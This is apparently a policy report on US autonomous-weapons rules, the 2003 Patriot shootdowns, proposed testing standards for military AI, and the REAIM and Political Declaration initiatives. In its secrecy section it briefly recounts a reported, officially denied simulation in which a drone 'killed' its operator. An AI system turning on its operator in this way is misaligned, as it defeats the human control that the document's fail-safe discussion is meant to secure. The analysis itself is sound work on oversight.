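The directive's central requirement is that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive never defines "appropriate". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the phrase requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate without manual control. A commander who checks an area, sets the limits and launches the weapon can therefore comply without seeing the target.

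The directive requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and retest the system after later software changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. Before a weapon enters service, its developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive does not set a failure rate or a number of trials, and researchers have tried to fill this gap.

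The directive's nearest thing to a fail-safe rule requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The jammed munition can't contact its operator, so it would have to stop if it could no longer attack within those limits. Losing the link alone doesn't require it to stop, so it may continue if it can still reach the chosen truck within the permitted time and area.

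The 2012 version had a more specific rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not pick targets that no authorised person had selected. The 2023 text has no such clause, though its definitions partly cover the same behaviour. A munition that homes in on the operator's chosen target remains semi-autonomous. One that may search for any launcher of a certain model does not, because a general type of target does not count as a selected group, and it therefore needs senior approval. Officials can now approve a drone that picks its own targets when jammed, which the 2012 rule prohibited for semi-autonomous drones.

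Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department's ethical principles for AI also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, and the US-led Political Declaration of 2023 has a similar clause. These provisions do not require every weapon to remain under an operator's control after launch.

The directive's definition of failure includes human error, jamming, decoys and software faults. Minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive explicitly rejects never attacking as a way to reach the lowest possible risk. Because the text does not quantify "acceptable", a reviewer could reasonably accept or refuse the 30 unwanted attacks in the jamming example.

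### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering conduct the first review with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials consider human judgement, limits on engagements, risks to people and things that are not targets, testing and a legal review. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially.

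Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this procedure. Autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack are also exempt, provided that they target objects and an operator supervises them. The exemption also covers non-lethal systems that act on equipment, such as jammers. All of these systems must still meet the directive's standards on design and testing.

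In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. The duties to test a weapon and to allow for human judgement would formally remain, but without the review, the armed service that wants the weapon would check its own compliance with most of them.

Outsiders can see little of this process. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. The department may have built no weapon that needed one, or it may have kept the reviews secret. A spokesperson told the defence technology news site DefenseScoop that the department "cannot comment" on the process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

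Basumallik and colleagues trace how Congress has used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence law, to obtain more information about autonomous weapons. The 2024 NDAA requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver. The 2026 act also requires the department to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document stating the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records that the same section added legal reviews to the yearly reports. However, a waiver can outlast its expected duration without a new notice.

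### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The exemption for supervised defences makes sense only if supervisors step in when the machine is wrong. American Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles from the ground, tested this assumption during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot's radar tracks an object, and its software classifies it by features such as speed and flight path. The crew has to approve a launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it.

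On 23 March 2003 an air-defence battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and so as a threat to the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the board of inquiry summary that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004.

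The British board found several causes. The software's criteria for this kind of missile were too broad because they were based on weapons from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery lacked the communications equipment to connect it to the wider air picture. Its crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, but had little practice in spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

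On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 near Karbala. US Central Command's investigation concluded that his plane had been mistaken for an Iraqi ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), after the fatal loss of the Tornado the army had crews keep their launchers on standby as a fail-safe, so that the system could not fire without a deliberate human step. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare. The order removed the fail-safe, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired at once.

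The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report released in January 2005. It judged the defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success but criticised the identification of friendly aircraft, the poor links between units and the way crews operated the system. Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but the war in Iraq involved nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 allied flights. Over that many flights, a system that mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a threat would produce about four false threats. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training.

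In both cases people could have prevented the launch but did not. More authority would not have helped the crew that fired on the Tornado, since they could already hold fire. They lacked time, and without a second source of information they had no particular reason to doubt the screen. Waiting was also risky, because a crew that hesitates over a real anti-radiation missile may die. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are poorly suited to watching a highly automated system and stepping in when it makes a rare error.

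People do sometimes overrule a machine. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov treated a satellite warning of five American missiles as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and he had minutes to think. An override is therefore most useful when the operator has an independent reason for doubt and enough time to act on it. The directive requires training and readable displays, which should help, but it does not set a minimum time for a decision or require a second source of information.

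Decision-support systems have the same problem. In September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control because AI shortens the time available to intervene, according to Army Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The 2023 text may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The directive had no fixed revision cycle before then, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline and what a new version would keep.

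The memorandum's main aim is to speed up the adoption of AI. It also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. These requirements are compatible with most of the fail-safes described above. However, the memorandum rules out an off-switch held by the supplier, because it requires the government to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on.

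Other decisions also suggest a preference for speed. In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". The department is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. The command is due to start operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

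A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would protect its troops and allies if a rapid revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes this as a concern about the "compressed" timetable. The Patriot cases support his concern. The Tornado was lost partly because of generic threat criteria and training that neglected false alarms, and realistic testing is meant to find such faults.

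Analysts also disagree about the definitions. CSIS wants to treat the whole chain that finds, selects and attacks a target as a weapon system, which could bring targeting software under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours updating the existing categories.

Whatever the new text contains, the directive is an order from the department's leaders to their own staff. Staff must follow it, and officials can refuse to approve a weapon that doesn't meet its requirements. But like the Pentagon's 2008 limit on cluster munitions, it creates no duty to other states. A government's public statements can bind it internationally. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France was bound by its announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But a statement is binding only if the government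 intended to be bound, and a set of instructions with a waiver clause is weak evidence of that intention.

The directive is also easy to withdraw. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told the armed services committees that the department can rewrite it at any time without a vote in Congress. The group asked Congress to require that a person approve each target, with enough time and information to judge it properly. That requirement goes well beyond the directive and would have addressed the lack of time and information among the Tornado's attackers.

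Congress has considered putting parts of the policy into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft NDAA for 2027 would write the senior review into law and create a record of failures and near misses. It would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The House committee's draft is less specific about weapons, but it covers software that recommends targets or shapes other decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It is unclear which provisions will become law. A defence secretary could no longer drop the enacted provisions by memorandum, but they would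 still create no duty to other states.

The Senate draft requires fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. Much of its text comes from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which requires such mechanisms when a system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack". A radio-controlled munition can't offer manual control while a jammer blocks its radio. Kelly's bill allows for this by applying the requirement only "when appropriate given system design", so a manufacturer could build a weapon with no link after launch and argue that manual control was never appropriate for it.

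## Researchers' proposals for technical limits and testing

The US directive requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons but leaves officials to decide how many trials are needed and how many failures are acceptable. Some AI researchers now want to help answer those questions, although their field's best-known statements on autonomous weapons called for a ban.

### The 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge

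In July 2015 AI researchers launched the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The signatories wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They expected these weapons to become cheap, because building them requires no rare materials, and to reach terrorists and dictators. An early count lists 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers (Future of Life Institute, 2015).

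Three years later, many of the same people signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, promising to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. The institute (2018) counted more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals as signatories at the launch. Google DeepMind signed as a company, and Elon Musk and Google's Jeff Dean signed as individuals. The pledge has no procedure for checking whether signatories keep it and no penalty for those who don't.

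Musk signed the pledge, and two of his companies, SpaceX and xAI, have since entered a Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Later phases include finding and engaging targets, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. The pledge covers only weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so whether this work breaks it depends on how much the person giving the voice commands decides.

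In spring 2026, Google signed a military contract that, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), has no restriction against autonomous weapons. Turner, a researcher who resigned over the deal, had sent the head of Google DeepMind a 25-page proposal for contract limits and oversight. Turner says the proposal went unattended until Google signed.

Researchers at these companies have also begun to argue that AI is too unreliable for some military uses. In March 2026 more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a court brief supporting the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on military use. Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government* quotes their view that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". Nearly 900 employees of the two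 companies signed a separate letter repeating the older demand that their employers refuse such work altogether, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

The 2018 signatories held that nobody should ever leave the decision to kill to a machine, so better software would not change their minds. But a claim that machines are too unreliable can stop being true as software improves, so there has to be a way to test it.

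### Which weapons count as AI-powered

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Harvard University and the US Army War College, proposes new tests and closer oversight for any system that meets two conditions. First, the system cannot function without machine learning (software that learns patterns from data), and this creates risks such as misidentifying targets or performing badly in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, the machine learning helps to select targets or apply force, or advises people who do, whether or not a human oversees it.

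This definition is nearly the reverse of the one in the Geneva experts' draft. It excludes the Harpy, which seeks radar in a simple, predictable way, and includes Maven, even though an officer makes the final choice. The group calls all these systems "AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems", a confusing name for software that only gives advice. But the definition covers cases where officers hurriedly approve a system's recommendations, which a treaty on autonomous weapons alone would miss.

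Applying it from outside is difficult because an inspector would have to know what software a weapon contains and whether the weapon could work without it. The group's examples include Estonia's THeMIS ground robot, which they describe as having autonomous navigation and "potentially targeting". A manufacturer could also argue that its neural network merely improves a conventional tracker and so isn't necessary.

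### The risks and the five proposals

Simmons-Edler and colleagues list five risks. Weapons may fail without anyone noticing, as when a model trained on forest scenes misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Operators may be unable to understand or override the software in time. Armies may start an arms race or deploy badly tested systems in tense areas, where a border robot could mistake warning shots for an attack. The other two risks affect AI researchers. Governments may restrict what they publish and whom they work with, and may draw civilian scientists into military programmes without giving them a clear choice. The group illustrates these risks mostly with scenarios, so it is hard to judge how often the failures happen in war.

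Two of the researchers' five proposals are bans. One is a binding prohibition on AI systems that make nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, along with at least tight limits on systems that advise on nuclear strategy. The other would ban "AI generals", meaning systems that give orders to human soldiers. Language models can sound confident when they are wrong, and people tend to trust fluent advice too much.

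The group also wants states to say when data centres and AI models used by both civilians and armies become lawful targets. Under Additional Protocol I, a civilian object can become one if it makes an effective contribution to military action. The group worries that individual researchers could become targets too. That probably overstates the danger, since civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. An attack on a data centre could still kill its staff, however.

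They also ask universities and companies to publish rules that separate civilian research from military work. These would include requirements to disclose military funding and protect students from being drawn into classified projects they did not choose.

The remaining proposal, international standards for testing, gives researchers the largest role. They would help set performance thresholds, check manufacturers' claims and look for failures that ordinary trials miss. Governments would run the tests with their own staff. A voluntary consortium of states would write and keep revising the standards, because the group thinks a treaty would be too rigid for technology that changes quickly.

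The group compares this consortium to the bodies that maintain internet protocols. Computer makers have a strong reason to follow those protocols, because a computer that ignores them cannot connect to others. The comparison is weaker for drones, which can fly without being tested. The group also leaves unclear how much the consortium could check, suggesting that it might coordinate audits and verify compliance but also that each government would do its own validation.

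### The Global Commission's recommendations

The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain at the first REAIM summit in 2023. Its 17 commissioners and chair include lawyers, military specialists and computer scientists. Two of them, Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, had signed the 2018 pledge. The commission's *Responsible by Design* (2025) recommends that states test military AI as thoroughly as other safety-critical systems, and invest enough in testing for commanders to trust military AI as much as comparable equipment without AI.

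Much of the researchers' technical advice is about keeping records. An audit trail should show which data trained and tested a model, how engineers configured and patched it, what the model produced and where people intervened. Militaries should also record malfunctions and enemy interference, and share the lessons between teams. Without these records, an investigator could hardly tell whether a mistaken strike was caused by the model, a recent patch or the operator.

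The commissioners want states to publish national testing standards and to test more often when a system learns from use, with checks after significant updates. They do not define "significant" or set a maximum failure rate. They also suggest making the requirements part of procurement, so that a company would have to show early on how it has reduced the risks.

The commissioners leave several legal forms open to states, which could start with soft law that has some means of implementation or work towards a framework convention. They want a binding agreement to prevent incidents involving military AI, modelled on the 1972 accord that set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft meeting at sea. They also call for a commitment "at a legally binding level" to human control over nuclear weapons, but accept national policy declarations as one way to achieve it.

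### What a testing standard would contain

A usable standard would begin by specifying the terrain, weather, targets, civilian traffic and enemy countermeasures for which the army wants to use the weapon. A requirement such as "works in daylight" is too vague to test. If the requirement is "identifies tracked vehicles from 500 metres, in rain, with satellite navigation jammed", testers know what to set up and commanders know where the result stops applying.

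It would then define a failure and specify whether to measure the failure rate per vehicle scanned or per mission. If software wrongly marks one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as military, a drone that scans 1,000 civilian vehicles per mission has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake each time it flies. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a 99.9% success rate per vehicle for a weapon that makes a serious error on most flights. Missed targets and ignored stop commands need separate counts, because a combined rate could hide a dangerous failure among harmless ones.

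GC REAIM warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. Testing decision-support software alone would not detect this bias, so tests have to include the officer who uses the software. Testers could slip 100 false recommendations into a realistic exercise and count how many the officer approves.

AI agents, which carry out several steps from a general instruction, also need to be tested on whether they understand orders as the operator meant them. "Hold at the bridge", for example, could mean wait there or stop anyone from crossing. *The Controllability Trap*, a proposal from March 2026, describes a test in which a panel of military operators writes instructions in their usual language, including orders to attack, change a mission or abort. Testers then compare the agent's interpretation with the intended meaning, including when an adversary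 has manipulated the context. If the agent understood 300 varied instructions without a mistake, testers could be 95% confident that it misreads fewer than 1% of similar ones.

The standard would also specify who runs the trials. The manufacturer wants to sell the weapon and the unit that ordered it wants it soon, so neither is an ideal judge. Independent testers need access to the software and the power to choose scenarios the developers haven't seen, and they should be required to report every trial.

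### How many trials are enough

Suppose a standard requires a failure rate below one in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, a weapon would have a 0.999 chance of getting through any single trial. Its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 95% confidence, that chance must fall below 5%:

0.999ⁿ < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

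The testers therefore need 2,995 trials without a failure, close to the figure for scattered landmines. For any small failure rate *p*, the number of trials needed is roughly 3/*p*. A single failure doesn't prove that the weapon is too dangerous, but the testers would then need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim, and about 6,300 after two failures. They have to set these requirements before testing starts, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes an unsafe weapon more likely to pass.

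A weapon that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail this test:

| True failure rate | Chance of 2,995 trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |

Even a weapon ten times better than the limit fails the test about a quarter of the time. This gives manufacturers a reason to repeat the test and report only the best result. If a weapon's true failure rate is one in 1,000 and a company runs the test ten times, it has a 40% chance of at least one clean run. Independent testers who publish the number of attempts would prevent this selective reporting.

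Using up 2,995 loitering munitions at $20,000 each would cost about $60 million. Testers can save money by flying the same drone repeatedly without a warhead or by running the software in a simulator. A simulator can run millions of trials overnight, but those trials measure performance only in the simulated world. Showing the software the same video 3,000 times adds almost no information, because the calculation assumes independent trials.

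### Why a good result expires

The calculation also assumes that trials resemble the weapon's later use. Suppose testers complete all 2,995 trials without a failure but run only 100 of them in snow. Those 100 trials show only that the failure rate in snow is below about 3%, so an army fighting through a snowy winter could still see up to about 30 failures per 1,000 attacks. To show a rate below one in 1,000 in each of ten conditions, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

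A machine-learning system may also get worse in environments its training covered. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe. As its developers adjust the software to do well in Europe, it can perform worse in the tropics, and nobody will notice until someone tests it there.

Test results are a weaker guide to performance against an enemy than to performance in bad weather, because an enemy looks for conditions in which the weapon fails. Suppose the software misidentifies any vehicle under a certain pattern of netting, and one vehicle in 10,000 happens to carry it. A test on 2,995 randomly chosen vehicles has a 74% chance of including none with that netting. If the enemy discovers the flaw and puts the netting on every vehicle, the failure rate rises from 0.01% to 100%. Wood, a philosopher who studies the ethics of war,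 makes the general point that testing military systems is never really complete because adversaries keep looking for ways to undermine them. Testers who act as the enemy can find some weaknesses first, but the flaws they find cannot support a claim about the overall failure rate.

The results of the 2,995 trials may not hold after a software update, because retraining a neural network to recognise a new truck can also change how it classifies a bus. An army that updated its drones every week and repeated the full test each time would need more than 155,000 trials a year. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise the US directive because it requires a new review after a substantial change but does not define "substantial" or specify how often to re-examine a model that keeps learning.

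A practical standard would probably require different levels of retesting for different changes. Every new version could go through a large library of recorded scenes, some of them hidden from the developers so that they can't tune the software to the answers. Changes to the model, the sensors or the list of targets would also require new field trials. Each certificate would name the software version and the conditions it covers, and would lapse after a fixed period because the enemy will have adapted. An army might still use an uncertified update in an emergency, but its commanders would know it was uncertified.

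### Secrecy

An enemy can learn a weapon's weaknesses from its test results. Simmons-Edler and colleagues reply that states can agree on methods without revealing sensitive details, since each government would test its own weapons. Two armies could both use the 2,995-trial rule without showing each other their drones. This is a good answer if the aim is to help a careful army avoid mistakes, but it does much less to reassure a rival, which would have only the other government's word that the tests took place.

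In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) call for checks involving several countries and for agreements on which code, data and logs inspectors may see. They note that inspectors enforcing the 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles used neutron measurements to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Inspectors do not yet have a comparable way to measure whether an AI model will escalate a crisis.

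Fujimoto and Benz suggest research into monitoring the computing power that militaries use to develop AI, which might be easier to measure than a model's behaviour. They suspect that computing power tracks risk more closely in military systems than in AI generally, but treat this as a hypothesis to test. The hypothesis seems doubtful for small weapons, since a model that recognises vehicles can run on a cheap chip inside a drone. They also concede that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because the same laboratories serve civilian and military purposes, and they expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

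Publishing failures may also discourage honest testing. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, discusses a widely reported story that an American drone "killed" its operator in a simulation. The US Air Force denied that the simulation had taken place, but critics still used the story to argue for new law. Wood argues that if every bad test leads to calls for cancellation, developers will learn to hide them. One compromise would be to give regulators and allied forces the full record and publish only the number of trials, the conditions and the final decision. Outsiders could then at least see whether a ministry ever rejects a system.

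### Rivals who skip the tests

Governments fear that a rival who tests less will deploy its weapons sooner. The usual reply is that poorly tested weapons also harm the side that uses them. One example is the Patriot battery that shot down a British jet in 2003. Wood gives another from 2007, when a group of F-22 fighters lost navigation and other systems as they crossed the international date line. In combat, a fault like that could have led to the loss of the aircraft.

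This reply works best for errors that hurt the weapon's owner. An army will pay to find out why its drones miss tanks or hit its own trucks, but it may care less about a fault that sometimes kills civilians on the other side. An army acting from self-interest would probably test for military effectiveness first. A shared standard is most useful for the tests that self-interest gives armies the least reason to run, but those are also the tests a rival gains most by skipping.

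### Whether standards make the weapons respectable

Supporters of a ban have reason to worry that a certificate would make autonomous weapons look acceptable. If it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide to kill, a failure rate of one in 1,000 doesn't make it right. A government could also point to its testing programme when others ask it to negotiate a treaty.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues answer that armies already use these weapons, and that tests would make broader principles such as meaningful human control "testable and enforceable". The history of landmine rules offers some support for combining the two approaches, since the 1996 limits on scattered mines did not prevent the ban a year later. But the limits may have made it easier for major military powers to stay out of the ban. A testing standard would be less likely to have this effect if it stated which uses are unacceptable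 whatever the test results, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues do for nuclear launch decisions.

### Signs of adoption

Armed forces and standards bodies have adopted parts of this agenda, mostly before the 2025 proposals appeared. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024, and GC REAIM cites its provisions on audits and on assurance throughout a system's life. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that British guidance from the same year proposed certification, outside audits and bans on delegating certain decisions, but did not settle how to validate models that keep adapting. The European Defence Agency, an EU body, published a paper on trustworthy military AI in 2025.

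The Standards Association of the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, produced the lifecycle framework on which GC REAIM based its advice. The framework is a white paper rather than a formal standard, so manufacturers cannot yet be certified against it. Several defence ministries, including those of Britain, South Korea and Singapore, commented on GC REAIM's work before publication, which shows interest but does not commit them to anything. It is unclear whether any government has taken steps to set up the proposed testing consortium.

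| Question | 2018 pledge | Proposed testing consortium | GC REAIM's testing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | People and organisations that sign | States that choose to join | States, armed forces and companies |
| What is required? | No part in making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons | Testing against shared, regularly revised standards | Thorough testing, audit trails, incident reports and published national standards |
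| Who checks? | Nobody | Each government, perhaps with audits through the consortium | Each state, with a suggested system of peer review |
| What does a breach cost? | Embarrassment | Not specified | Nothing, unless a state writes the advice into law or contracts |
| How easily can someone withdraw? | At any time | Probably at any time, since membership is voluntary | There is no commitment to withdraw from |

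## State declarations: the Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Researchers can propose testing standards, but armies will follow them only if governments tell them to. Dozens of governments have publicly endorsed testing, training and human responsibility for military AI through two voluntary initiatives, which both began at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. The United States launched the Political Declaration, which only states can endorse. The Netherlands and South Korea founded the REAIM summits, where companies, researchers and campaigners also take part. Both initiatives cover decision-support systems and other military software as well as autonomous weapons.

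### The Political Declaration's ten measures

The US State Department presented the first version of the Political Declaration in The Hague. It contained twelve sets of best practices and built on American and NATO principles, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law. By October the department had announced no endorsements. It then cut the text to ten measures, dropping a clause on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and in November 45 other countries joined. China did not join, and Wang of the South China Morning Post reported that analysts thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options.

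In March 2024 the endorsing states divided nine of the measures among three working groups (Breaking Defense, *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, 2024).

| Working group | Led by | Measures it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Austria | Ensure lawful use through steps such as legal reviews; have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems; minimise unintended bias |
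| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Take appropriate care; train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias; keep records that defence staff can audit |
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Give systems explicit, well-defined uses; test them throughout their lives; build in safeguards against failure |

The remaining measure is that armed forces should adopt and implement the principles.

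Of the measures in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the one on safeguards is the closest to a fail-safe rule. Under the final text, states should be able to respond to unintended behaviour, for example "by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Because an off-switch is only an example, a munition that nobody can contact after launch could meet the measure by limiting its own search time and area. What counts as unintended is also debatable, since the Patriot software that misclassified a British jet in 2003 was following its designers' criteria.

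The other measures leave states as much discretion. Six of the ten contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and none sets a failure rate or a deadline. Only a state's own defence personnel have to be able to audit its records.

The endorsing states also promised to "release appropriate information" about how they implement the measures. Outsiders could check this promise more easily than any other in the text, but each state decides what is appropriate to release, and when.

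### What became of the working groups

By March 2024, 54 states, including the United States, had endorsed the declaration, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). It is unclear whether any more have joined since. Most leading American allies had endorsed it, and CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) also lists Libya and the Dominican Republic as endorsers.

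Delegates from 60 countries, 14 of which were observers, met near Washington that month. The Pentagon demonstrated an online toolkit that helps officials apply ethical principles to AI projects. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper". The working groups had a year to explore the details before a second meeting in 2025.

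The groups lost their main sponsor before the end of that year. Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, reports that the Biden administration held only one such meeting and that all work on the declaration paused after the change of government in early 2025. Anything the groups had drafted by then has had little visible influence.

The Trump administration has since moved further from the declaration's approach. In January 2026 the Pentagon called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" in an AI strategy that restricts the use of AI only to "any lawful use", according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Some of the declaration's engineering aims remain in US policy, since the president's June 2026 memorandum still requires systems that people can monitor and correct. The declaration also grew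 out of ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, during Trump's first term. The United States could therefore keep following many of the measures without promoting them abroad. It has not needed to withdraw formally, because a government can simply stop taking part.

### The three REAIM documents

Each REAIM summit has ended with a document that governments could endorse.

| Document | Endorsing states | United States | China | Main addition |
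|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes | An invitation to write national strategies |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | A list of high-impact uses, and human control over nuclear decisions |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No | Testing rules in procurement, incident reports and a responsible official |

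The United States and China both endorsed the 2023 document, partly because it required so little. Its signatories promised to continue the discussion and invited states to develop their own frameworks. Russia was not invited, and Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse the text. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported complaints from human rights experts and academics that the text failed to address dangers such as AI-guided drones. The text also qualified its call for human oversight with the words "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities", as quoted by Courthouse News. An officer who approves targets in a few seconds each is under those constraints, so the wording could excuse the rushed approvals that oversight most needs to prevent.

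The 20-point Blueprint issued in Seoul (REAIM, 2024) is more specific about where the dangers lie. It singles out weapons, combat decision-support systems, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Under the Blueprint, humans remain accountable for the effects of AI and can never transfer that responsibility to a machine. It also revives the idea, which the Americans had dropped from their declaration, that people should keep control of every action critical to a decision on using nuclear weapons.

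China, which has nuclear weapons, and several Latin American governments that want them abolished both objected to that clause. Thirty countries sent representatives to Seoul but did not endorse the Blueprint, according to *Global powers are grappling with ‘responsible’ use of military AI*. China was one of them, and Just Security gives the nuclear wording as its main objection. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports that the Latin American governments feared that rules on how to decide about using nuclear weapons would make owning them seem legitimate. The report, written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, covers five regional consultations that governments held in 2025.

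Spain hosted the third summit in February 2026, after a delay of several months. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 endorsed the Pathways to Action at the summit. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists 45 endorsing states, including Britain, France, Pakistan, Turkey and Ukraine. Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, are not on the list. Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, endorsed the text.

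The Pathways document mostly lists actions for defence ministries. REAIM (2026) invites states to put testing requirements into their procurement rules and to link each system to the uses for which they have tested it. It suggests that they keep audit trails, report incidents and consider digital forensics for investigations after an attack. It also asks each state to consider appointing someone to coordinate the work, such as a chief responsible AI officer. Its suggestions for cooperation include that states visit one another's research centres and arrange how to communicate in a crisis.

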